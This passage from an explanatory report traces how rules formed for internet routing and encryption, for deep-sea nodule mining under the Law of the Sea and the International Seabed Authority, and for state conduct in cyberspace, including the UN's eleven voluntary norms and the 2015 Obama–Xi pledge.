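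The checks work better than that share suggests, because a few large carriers that reject false routes protect the smaller networks behind them. IPinfo found that a typical valid route reached 596 of the routers that feed public collections of routing data, while a typical invalid one reached two. Tests with actual traffic are less reassuring. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of sending 169.5 million probes to IPv6 addresses whose announced routes failed the check. Fewer than 10 per cent of probes went only towards the invalid source when a legitimate alternative existed, but about a quarter did when there was none.

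The biggest recent increase in signing came from central action by China's national registry, which began publishing records for the country's main providers in April 2026. Kentik reports that coverage rose from 4 to 81 per cent by July. By IPinfo's count, China accounted for almost 60 per cent of the past year's worldwide gain in protected addresses.

The records still don't stop an attacker from announcing a false path that ends with the rightful network's number. A newer kind of record lists a network's upstream providers so that others can spot impossible paths. Only 556 networks had published one by the end of 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) reports 4,136 by 16 November 2026, still a small fraction of all networks.

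IPv6 has taken even longer to spread because an IPv6-only computer cannot talk directly to one that uses only the older IPv4. An operator that adopts IPv6 must run both or pay for equipment that translates between them. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) explains that established providers had invested heavily in IPv4 and wanted a return on it, whereas newcomers such as Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile company, found IPv6 cheaper. APNIC estimates worldwide IPv6 capability at 42 per cent, lower than Google's figure because APNIC weights each country by its number of internet users. In Ford's figures the share is 73 per cent in France and 72 in India, but 10 in Spain and 4 in Egypt. DARPA could turn off the old protocol in 1983, but by 1998 nobody had the authority to do so.

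Once web encryption began to spread, it spread faster. It stops anyone between a website and its visitor from reading or altering the page. A site can adopt it without waiting for other sites, and since late 2015 a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt has issued the necessary certificates for free. A handful of companies also make nearly all browsers, which, unlike routers, sit between every website and its visitors. Thompson and colleagues put the encrypted share of page visits at 30 to 45 per cent in 2015, twenty years after the technology appeared, and at 95 to 99 per cent around 2020.

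Browser makers were only partly responsible for the spread of web encryption. More than half of the pages that Chrome users loaded on desktop computers were already encrypted in November 2016, according to Chromium Blog's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016), and Chrome didn't begin labelling all unencrypted sites "Not Secure" until 2018. However, site owners knew that stricter treatment was coming, and Google had favoured encrypted sites in its search results since 2014. The plateau in encryption after 2020 is better evidence that enforcement matters. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic and found that many had not given the change attention, though it was not especially difficult.

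DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) note in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that users often miss labels, which appear only after the connection has exposed the user's data. Since October 2026, Chrome has by default asked permission before opening an unencrypted public site. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. The same default would have been intolerable in 2015, when most visits would have triggered a warning, so browser makers could enforce the norm strictly only after most sites had adopted it.

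Browser makers can now impose new requirements quickly. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificates that depend on an issuer's P-256 key, a widely used type. Site owners have 102 days from the announcement to replace these certificates before Chrome users see a full-page warning on their sites.

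Google's and its users' interests overlap here but are not identical. Encryption protects people from criminals on a café's wireless network and stops internet providers from inserting advertisements into pages. It also makes it harder for providers to collect data on what their customers read, but Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, can still collect such data through its own services.

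## Deep-sea mining

Rules for deep-sea mining came before the industry, whereas the internet's engineers wrote rules for networks that were already running. Governments and companies have argued over the mining rules since the 1960s, and commercial mining has still not begun.

### Nodules and who owns them

Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie on the muddy ocean floor, mostly four to six kilometres down, and grow by a few millimetres in a million years. The British research ship HMS *Challenger* found the first ones in 1873. The main field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which covers about 4.4 million square kilometres between Hawaii and Mexico. According to an estimate in a Congressional Research Service report (2024), the zone holds more nickel, cobalt and manganese than all known deposits on land.

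To mine nodules, a company would drive a large collecting vehicle across the seabed, pump the nodules up a pipe to a ship, and return the leftover water and mud to the sea. At 12 kilograms of nodules per square metre, a mine producing 3 million tonnes a year would have to clear 250 square kilometres every year. Few investors would pay for that without an assurance that no rival would clear the same ground first. The early disputes were largely about who could give that assurance.

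A coastal state controls the minerals on its continental shelf, out to 200 nautical miles and sometimes further. No state owns the seabed beyond that, which lawyers call the Area. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly adopted the phrase in 1970 with no votes against, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 gave it legal content. No state may claim sovereignty over the Area or its minerals, mining there must benefit humankind as a whole, and states must share the income fairly (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). The Outer Space Treaty also refers to benefiting all countries, but it created no duty to share income and no body to collect it.

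### Claims before the treaty

In November 1974, a few months before the UN conference negotiating the Convention met in Geneva, the American company Deepsea Ventures notified the US Secretary of State that it had discovered a nodule deposit in the Pacific. It claimed the exclusive right to mine the deposit and asked for diplomatic protection. The claim covered 60,000 square kilometres, about twice the area of Belgium, which the company promised to halve later. Deepsea Ventures' *Notice of Discovery and Claim of Exclusive Mining Rights* (1975) was on file with a county court clerk in Virginia and a recorder of deeds in Delaware, offices that record land titles.

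The State Department declined to recognise any exclusive right, although it held that American companies were free to mine. It reasoned that mining was a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, which is open to everyone and gives no one exclusive control of an area. Deepsea Ventures could therefore mine but had no way to keep competitors out.

Congress tried to solve this problem in 1980 with the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act*, which set up what it described as an interim procedure until states agreed on an international regime. The Act let the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency, license companies to explore and later to mine, but barred commercial production before 1988. Congress claimed no sovereignty over the seabed or ownership of it. It also recorded the government's legal opinion, now in the US Code, that seabed mining was a high-seas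 freedom, subject to reasonable regard for other states.

A licence on these terms could exclude only people under American jurisdiction. Congress extended the licence's reach through mutual recognition, under which the United States and another country would each keep their companies off the other's sites. The United States called these partners "reciprocating States" in a note published by the United Nations (1986). West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and Italy passed similar laws, and in 1984 eight industrial states agreed not to license overlapping sites. Their companies had most of the relevant technology, so the agreement could work without other countries' consent. NOAA issued licences to four consortia, three of them multinational.

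The licences protected their holders from one another. The Act also set environmental conditions and a tax on production to help meet any payments due under a future treaty, but there was no production, so the tax raised no money. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) observed that, with few exceptions, the consortia's only major activity seemed to be securing legal advantages, above all assured access to the best sites. They added that firm practice by companies can shape international law if governments adopt or tolerate it.

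### What the treaty gave the early claimants

In April 1982 the treaty's negotiators offered the early claimants pioneer-investor status. An investor qualified if it had spent at least $30 million on seabed mining by the start of 1983, with at least a tenth of that on surveying a particular site. Developing countries had two more years to qualify. A pioneer received exclusive exploration rights over as much as 150,000 square kilometres and priority in production once mining began. In return, it had to survey enough ground for two mines, hand one site to the new international authority, and give up half of its own site within eight years. It could still keep up to 75,000 square kilometres, more than Deepsea Ventures had originally claimed.

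India registered first, in August 1987, and France, Japan and the Soviet Union followed that December. France and Japan had also joined the 1984 agreement among industrial states, so they had a claim under either system. The United States had voted against the Convention, and Britain and West Germany had refused to sign it, largely because of its mining provisions.

The industrial states' own licensing laws gave them an outside option like those in the bargaining models. The treaty's supporters had a poor alternative, because an authority without the industrial states would have had little money or technology. By late 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later, but hardly any of them were industrial. In July 1994 governments adopted an agreement that rewrote the mining provisions.

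| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Ceiling tied to growth in nickel demand | No ceiling |
| Technology | Miners had to sell it to the authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, if asked | No compulsory transfer |
| The Enterprise | States had to help finance its first mine | It must begin with joint ventures, and states need not finance it |
| Amending the system | A later conference could bind states that disagreed | No such power |

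The agreement also made it hard to reject an application. If the expert commission recommends a mining application, the 36-member Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each of its voting groups. Three of those groups have four members, so two states in one of them can block a rejection that the other 34 members support.

Germany, Italy, Japan, France and Britain had all joined by 1997. Bargaining power only partly explains the concessions. Metal prices were low and market economics was in fashion, so developing countries may have thought they were giving up little. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. Members still reserve a Council seat for the United States, and in July 2026 they elected Italy on the understanding that it would step aside if the United States joined.

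### How the International Seabed Authority works

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, has more than 170 members. A company that wants to explore needs a member state to sponsor it and take responsibility for supervising it. A commission of 41 experts reviews the application, and the Authority's Council decides whether to approve it. A contract gives exclusive exploration rights for 15 years, which the Council can extend by five years at a time. The Authority has issued 31 contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

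An applicant from an industrial state seeking nodule rights must offer two areas of equal estimated value, along with its survey data. The Authority chooses one and reserves it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The applicant doesn't know which area it will keep, so it gains nothing by offering one that is worse than the other.

Reserved areas can still end up with companies from rich countries. Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) obtained its contract for reserved areas in 2011, sponsored by Nauru, a Pacific island state that international bodies now call Naoero. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, owns both NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining. Tonga, which had earlier rented out orbital slots, sponsors the latter. Nauru has about 12,000 people and could not have surveyed the seabed on its own, so sponsorship may be its only realistic way to profit, though most of the profit would go to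 foreign shareholders.

The Authority adopted rules for exploring for nodules in 2000 and has been working for years on the rest of its mining code, which would govern commercial extraction. *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025) reported that the Council had finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations. A year later, the Council had still not agreed on environmental limits, payments, inspection or how to decide who really controls a contractor. The delay affects exploration too. Many contractors have spent much less than they projected, and they blame the missing rules.

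### Nauru's two-year notice

The negotiators of the 1994 agreement foresaw delay, so they allowed a state whose company intends to apply to mine to ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the mining plan under the Convention and whatever rules exist. Nauru made this request in mid-2021 on NORI's behalf.

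The two years ran out in July 2023. The Council declared that commercial mining should not begin without rules and set a new target of 2025 for adopting them, which it also missed. NORI never filed the mining application that would have tested the clause. States disagreed about whether the Council could refuse such an application. Those that wanted more time lost nothing when the date passed. At the Authority's July 2026 meeting, Nauru complained that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one".

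The notice may have helped Nauru's opponents. In 2022 Palau, Fiji and Samoa began campaigning for a moratorium. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries, more than a quarter of the Authority's members, supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause. MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) reports that governments pressed for a ban again before the climate summit that November. The timing is consistent with the deadline having mobilised opponents, but scientists' warnings were also accumulating in those years.

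### The American permits

The Metals Company announced in March 2025 that it would seek permission under the 1980 US law instead. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The company applied through an American subsidiary, TMC USA, and in 2026 it combined its requests for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit into a single application. NOAA published it in August, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). On 9 November the company told investors to expect a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

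Other companies are following. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) describes a Canadian firm that wants about 150,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the maximum area allowed to a pioneer in 1982. On 4 December, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced that NOAA had found its application fully compliant. This is a step in the review and does not mean the application has been approved.

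Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026 over NOAA's certification of TMC USA's exploration application. They accuse the agency of withholding studies of the project's effects and evidence that the company meets the law's requirements (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Because the case concerns procedure, a victory for the groups would probably delay a licence without ruling out mining.

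An American permit would still be weaker than it might have been in the 1980s. Seven of the eight states in the 1984 agreement have since joined the Convention, and the Authority's members have agreed not to recognise seabed mineral rights acquired outside the Convention. The permit could keep other American companies away, but not Chinese ones, and buyers in member states might doubt that the seller legally owned the metal.

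### The Authority's response

Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, called any unilateral mining a violation of international law. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations, and in January 2026 Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors. All replied that they had nothing to report, though two also told her the inquiry was unlawful.

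NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining then took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes these as the first contentious cases to reach the tribunal's seabed chamber. NORI wanted the chamber to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July, the judges unanimously told the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions, but they did not stop the inquiry (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order*, 2026). The Metals Company welcomed the order as protection for its subsidiaries' rights, and the International Seabed Authority (2026) replied that it would continue to carry out its mandate.

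Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years. Several governments insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace argued that data NORI collected under its contract with the Authority informed TMC USA's application to Washington. The extension lets the parent company keep exclusive rights under the international system while it seeks an American permit, much as France and Japan took part in rival systems in the 1980s. Nauru also has a stake in both routes, because NORI will pay Nauru's government if TMC USA mines, according to Greenpeace International.

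The American applications overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas. At the July meeting, members considered asking the tribunal's seabed chamber for an advisory opinion on whether the ban on appropriating the Area binds every state, and whether members must refuse to recognise rights to minerals taken from it. They supported the request in principle but could not agree on the questions, and postponed the matter to 2027.

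### Leases in American waters

The United States is also selling leases on its own continental shelf, where the common heritage principle does not apply and the Authority has no jurisdiction. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handles these leases, while NOAA handles applications for international waters. The bureau held the first lease sale on 19 November 2026, off American Samoa. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that one company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. A federal judge had already found that regulators broke wildlife protection law, according to *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (Euronews, 2026), and conservation groups have promised to get the leases voided. The United States has also planned an auction near the Northern Mariana Islands,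 as *US opens vast Pacific seabed to mining* (Tomesco, 2026) reported in August.

### The case for mining and the case for waiting

Supporters of the American route argue that a treaty cannot take rights away from states that never joined it. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* applies this principle to seabed mining, which it regards as a high-seas freedom older than the Convention. American delegates told the Authority in July 2026 that the treaty's mining regime is a contract among its members. They also argued that long delays carry their own risks, because China and a few other producers dominate the supply of metals needed for batteries and weapons. Mining companies add that nodules lie loose on the seabed, so they can be collected without blasting and without clearing forests or villages.

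Many of the Authority's members reply that the ban on appropriating the Area now binds everyone. The United States has a better claim to be a persistent objector than the equatorial countries had over geostationary orbit, because it set out its position in the 1980 Act and voted against the Convention in 1982. But it had supported the 1970 declaration, on the understanding that a treaty would later define common heritage. It also claims no ownership of the seabed. The remaining dispute is whether taking the nodules amounts to appropriating the Area, or whether a miner can own the nodules it collects as a fishing crew owns its catch.

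Opponents of deep-sea mining argue that some of the environmental damage would be permanent on any human timescale. Many deep-sea animals live attached to nodules, which take millions of years to form. When scientists returned to the site of a 1979 mining test 44 years later, the machine's tracks were still visible, although some small animals had recolonised them. Mining would also stir up clouds of sediment that drift beyond the mined area. Scientists don't know how far the harm from full-scale mining would spread. Opponents therefore want to wait for better evidence, and miners respond that some of it can come only from trial mining.

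Metal producers on land could lose as well. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited consultants who warned that seabed mining could cut yearly tax income from land mines by hundreds of millions of dollars each in countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Indonesia, the Philippines and South Africa. Oceans North concluded that the Authority could not compensate these countries and still have money to share. Buyers would gain from cheaper metal, but under the common heritage principle, states were supposed to benefit too.

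### Environmental duties before any mining

The Convention requires the Authority to protect the marine environment from the effects of mining, and the 1994 agreement requires every application to include an assessment of the proposed work's likely environmental impact. Contractors must also study the life on their sites while they explore. States accepted these protective duties decades before anyone was ready to mine.

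States probably accepted environmental rules for the seabed in 1982 partly because the rules interfered with no existing business. No seabed mines were operating, and few states knew whether they would ever have one. Countries that mined the same metals on land had reason to welcome rules that might make seabed metal more expensive. In contrast, the two superpowers had nuclear tests and orbital experiments to defend when they kept environmental protection out of the 1963 space declaration. The comparison is imperfect because environmental law developed a great deal between 1963 and 1982.

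States also found it easier to agree on a general duty than on its details. Delegates are still negotiating how much sediment or noise to allow, and whether a company must run a small test before it applies and a pilot mine before full production. Some think two trials would cost too much. These details will determine how much the duty costs miners, and states are settling them now that some have companies ready to start mining.

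These duties are vulnerable because the United States is not a party to the Convention. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that the country is still bound by customary duties to prevent pollution, take due care and assess impacts in advance, whatever its position on who owns the nodules. On this argument, the Convention's more specific requirement that national mining rules be no less effective than international ones is only evidence of what due care means. The Authority's mining code is unfinished, which makes that standard harder to define. Pollution law also has a gap, because the 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea excluded discharges from seabed mining on the assumption that a seabed regime would cover them.

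US officials call the environmental requirements in American law strong and science-based. But the US government alone would set them, and could relax them, for a seabed that other states regard as shared. If American licensees could mine on easier terms, companies from other countries would have a reason to ask for the same terms.

Member states can still act against those who help a miner outside the system. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, proposes copying the measures governments use against unregulated fishing, such as port controls and limits on market access, which affect operators whose own states have not joined a treaty. Member states could also restrain their own companies. For example, the *Hidden Gem*, the ship The Metals Company has used for its mining tests, belongs to Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, a party to the Convention that supports a pause.

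## Norms for state conduct in cyberspace

The United States, Britain, Israel, Russia and China had been breaking into foreign networks for years by the time UN experts began to agree on rules for state hacking, around 2013. By contrast, states accepted duties to protect the deep seabed long before anyone could mine it. The governments that hacked rarely admitted it, which limited the law they could make. When a government denies an operation, other states have nothing to accept or protest, so its conduct can hardly become customary law as Sputnik's flight did.

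### Why spying stayed out of the rules

The governments that are best at spying through computer networks would lose the most from a ban on it, and they could not check whether rivals complied, because successful intrusions go unnoticed. A ban on causing blackouts or shutting down hospitals suits these governments much better. Their economies depend on computers, so they have a lot to lose from such attacks, and they rarely want to cause a blackout in peacetime. Victims also notice a blackout, even if they cannot immediately prove who caused it. North Korea has less reason to want such a ban, because it has few networks to protect and many potential targets abroad.

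There is also a reasonable argument for spying, because a government that can see a rival's forces is less likely to panic about them. This is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated each other's spy satellites.

But spies and saboteurs both start by getting into a network unnoticed, so a rule that allows one and forbids the other is hard to apply until the damage is done. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) describes how Russian government hackers compromised dozens of American energy firms, including their operational networks. The center thought the hackers might have wanted intelligence, a way to disrupt supply, industrial secrets for Russian companies, or all three.

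### What the leading states did

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged a role. The program also spread to tens of thousands of computers unrelated to the plant, though it did them little harm.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents showing that the agency and its partners collected internet traffic on a huge scale. Their targets included allied leaders and Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. American officials answered that they spied for national security and did not steal trade secrets to help American companies. They wanted a norm against only the second kind of spying.

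This distinction suited a country whose companies owned an unusually large share of the world's valuable secrets. It meant less to China, where the state owns many of the largest firms and treats industrial growth as a matter of national strength. The United States had once been a latecomer to industry too. In 1789 Samuel Slater left England, which forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate, and used his knowledge of English spinning machines to help set up a mill in Rhode Island. American leaders then welcomed people like him.

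American officials kept to the distinction even when it hurt them. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) counts the loss of federal personnel records to Chinese hackers among the Obama administration's spectacular failures. The records covered more than 21 million people. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, still treated the theft as ordinary espionage and suggested to senators that the United States was in no position to complain.

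### Eleven voluntary norms

Russia put the subject on the UN's agenda in 1998. From 2004 the General Assembly convened a series of small expert groups, each of which could issue a report only if all its members agreed. It later added working groups open to all UN member states.

| Year | Body | States taking part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Expert group | 15 | Agreed that international law applies to cyberspace |
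| 2015 | Expert group | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2017 | Expert group | 25 | No agreed report |
| 2021 | Expert group | 25 | Explained how to apply each norm |
| 2021 | First open working group | Any UN member | Endorsed the existing framework |
| 2025 | Second open working group | Any UN member | Permanent forum, no new norms |

Healey and Maurer (2016), in *Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict*, recalled that only a few years earlier governments had accepted almost no global norms in this field, and suggested calling 2015 the "Year of Global Cyber Norms". The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) recommends that states should:

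1. cooperate to make the use of information technology more stable and secure;
2. consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to tell who was responsible;
3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
4. exchange information and help prosecute criminals and terrorists;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy;
6. not damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, in breach of international law;
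7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
9. keep supply chains secure and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
10. encourage people to report software flaws and share remedies;
11. not harm other states' computer emergency teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

Only the sixth and eleventh norms directly restrain a government's own hackers, and none of the eleven forbids spying. The sixth, which covers attacks on critical infrastructure, applies only to attacks that already breach international law, and under the report, norms do not limit otherwise lawful conduct. Each state also decides which of its infrastructure is critical. Whether Stuxnet would have broken the sixth norm depends on whether an enrichment plant counts as critical infrastructure and whether the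 sabotage was lawful, and the text leaves both questions open.

The United States got its preferred wording on infrastructure and emergency teams into the report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. Those norms still protect anyone who relies on electricity or a hospital, and the states that wrote them gave up a kind of attack they might have wanted to use. The other norms fall more heavily on latecomers. A government with a large security agency can protect its infrastructure and trace attacks from its territory far more easily than one with a handful of specialists, and the experts acknowledged that developing countries might not manage this until they had more capacity.

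Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, argued that promoters of cyber norms had concentrated on what the norms should say and neglected how norms work. They divided a norm into four parts: the group it applies to, the behaviour it calls for, a sense that this behaviour is proper, and a shared expectation that the group's members will behave that way. A committee can write down the first two, but the others develop only through later interaction. They listed three tools for developing them: incentives, persuasion, and socialisation, in which states conform because they want to belong. The forum also matters. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, pointed out that states that identify with the UN feel more pull from its norms than from those of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping led by China and Russia.

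### Experts' manuals and rival treaties

Western governments mostly argued that existing law was enough if states could agree on how it applied. Two groups of lawyers, invited by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, tried to work out how it did. The first Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, has 95 rules on hacking and armed conflict. The second, published in 2017, has 154 rules that also cover peacetime. The first group agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because of the damage it caused. The second group concluded that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method a spy uses might.

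The manuals are not binding, and governments have used them less than scholars have. In "A Rule Book on the Shelf?", cited by Tsagourias (2019) in *The Slow Process of Normativizing Cyberspace*, Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven cyber operations since 2013 and found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules. Victims often avoided legal arguments, perhaps to keep their options open. By October 2026 only 37 states, fewer than one in five UN members, had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. These few may shape the law for the rest, since silence can sometimes count as acceptance.

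China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed an international code of conduct in 2011, and submitted a revised version in 2015 with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, the other two members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation at the time. The code would have committed states not to use information technology to interfere in one another's internal affairs, and recognised a state's right to control its "information space". Western governments feared that this would legitimise censorship, and the UN expert group's 2015 report merely noted the proposal. Russia has since pressed for a binding treaty on state hacking, while opponents reply that nobody could verify compliance. Both positions match their holders' interests, because a treaty would constrain the United States most if states obeyed it, and would constrain Russia little if Russia could cheat undetected.

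Russia had more success with a treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe had already drawn up one, the Budapest Convention, in 2001 with help from the United States, Canada and Japan. Chua (2017), in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, notes that China took no part in negotiating it and had a major objection to its article on searching computers across borders. Russia had the same objection. In 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin work on a UN convention, despite opposition from most Western governments. The convention the Assembly adopted in December 2024 borrowed heavily from Budapest, so the first movers lost control of the forum but kept many of their rules.

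The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Its parties must criminalize hacking and related conduct and help one another collect electronic evidence of serious crimes. Human rights groups and technology companies warned that repressive governments could use these powers to pursue their critics. The convention does not limit hacking by governments themselves.

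### A permanent forum

In 2018 the General Assembly set up both an expert group that the United States favoured and a working group, open to all member states, that Russia proposed. Both groups reached agreement in 2021. A second open working group then met until July 2025. According to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), members of this second group agreed on three annual reports and a final one while other negotiations were failing.

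States reached agreement partly by leaving disputes unresolved. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), they reaffirmed the eleven norms and added none, although several states had proposed new ones. They also postponed finishing a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the existing norms, and Digital Watch reported that this disappointed many delegations.

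They did agree to replace the temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which works in five-year cycles that end with a review conference. Its opening session in March 2026 closed without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead its two specialist groups. States settled both by the first full meeting in July. According to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), Russia again called for binding agreements at that meeting. Every decision needs consensus, so one state can block a new norm. The specialist groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping states build up their defences, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

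A single state can also block an outside organisation's accreditation. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that governments blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied, and did not have to give reasons. Many of those organisations run networks, respond to incidents or study attacks. Defenders of the procedure reply that every state agreed to it. Delegates to the working groups before 2025 had to settle on a text by a deadline, whereas delegates to the Mechanism can postpone a dispute for years.

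### What companies proposed

Companies own most of the networks that governments negotiate about, and some have proposed norms of their own. In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a Digital Geneva Convention. Under it, governments would promise not to attack companies or civilian infrastructure, and to report software flaws to manufacturers instead of hoarding, selling or exploiting them. An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was behind them.

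In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked computers around the world. It relied on a flaw in Microsoft's Windows that the NSA had known about and kept for its own use until somebody stole and published the agency's tools. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many users had not installed it. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, and officials estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack. The NSA's secrecy about the flaw had exposed people who had nothing to do with intelligence work.

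Microsoft's proposal would have protected those people, but it placed nearly all the new duties on governments. It created no liability for companies that sell insecure software, and it would have made Microsoft's products safer while others bore the burden. No government took it up as a draft treaty. In April 2018, 34 technology companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, in which they promised not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses.

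President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, with the backing of more than fifty states and several hundred companies and other organisations. Its nine principles include protecting elections, infrastructure and the basic workings of the internet, and preventing private companies from hacking back at their attackers. Few of the states most active in hacking were among its early supporters. The United States joined only in 2021, and Russia and China did not join. The Call has no means of checking compliance.

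### The pledge between Obama and Xi

The best evidence that a cyber norm changed behaviour comes from a joint affirmation by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping. On 25 September 2015, they announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. It carried no penalties, and a writer at War on the Rocks thought "agreement" too formal a word for it. *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (Segal, 2016) reports that China made a similar deal with Britain a month later and that the G20 states accepted the norm that November.

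Neither government had inspectors, so the evidence came from security companies. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 intrusions that the company attributed to 72 groups in China or working in China's interests. Of these, 182 were into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives FireEye's monthly figures as more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

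Chua read monthly counts off FireEye's chart to see whether the pledge made a difference. The counts fell from 35 in December 2014 to 15 in August 2015 (57 per cent), and from 10 that September to 3 the following May (70 per cent). Chua concluded that the pledge did not cause the fall but sped it up and made it steadier. The counts are too small to support that conclusion. If the earlier rate of decline had continued, the count would have reached about 4 in May 2016 instead of 3. Counts close to zero also fluctuate less. A public log of attacks worldwide showed no corresponding drop, averaging about 73 a month in 2014, 85 in 2015 and 89 in 2016, but it does not separate Chinese attacks from others.

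FireEye's measure is limited to the company's customers and includes government targets, which the pledge did not protect. The monthly figures add up to far more than 262, so a long intrusion must count in several months, and those figures would also fall if victims expelled hackers sooner. FireEye noted that stolen navigation technology could serve a navy or a manufacturer, so an observer often can't tell whether a theft broke the pledge.

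Several other things could explain the decline:

- **American pressure.** In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for such conduct, and officials let it be known that they were preparing to use them just before Xi's visit.
- **Reform in China.** Xi was centralising the armed forces' hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain.
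- **A change of personnel.** Some analysts told The Hill's *China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test* that Beijing had moved commercial spying from the army to the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency.
- **Better hackers.** Fewer, more careful intrusions can yield as much and are harder to detect.
- **Different targets.** Segal cites the security company Kaspersky, which found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016.

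Pressure and reform fit the timing best, since both began before or during the decline. The pledge may still have mattered as a way to avoid sanctions, the kind of incentive Finnemore and Hollis had in mind. Snowden's disclosures had weakened an earlier American attempt to confront China over commercial theft. FireEye recounts that officials had gathered public support for the confrontation in early 2013, and that the disclosures then drew attention to American spying just as Obama was preparing to raise the issue with Xi.

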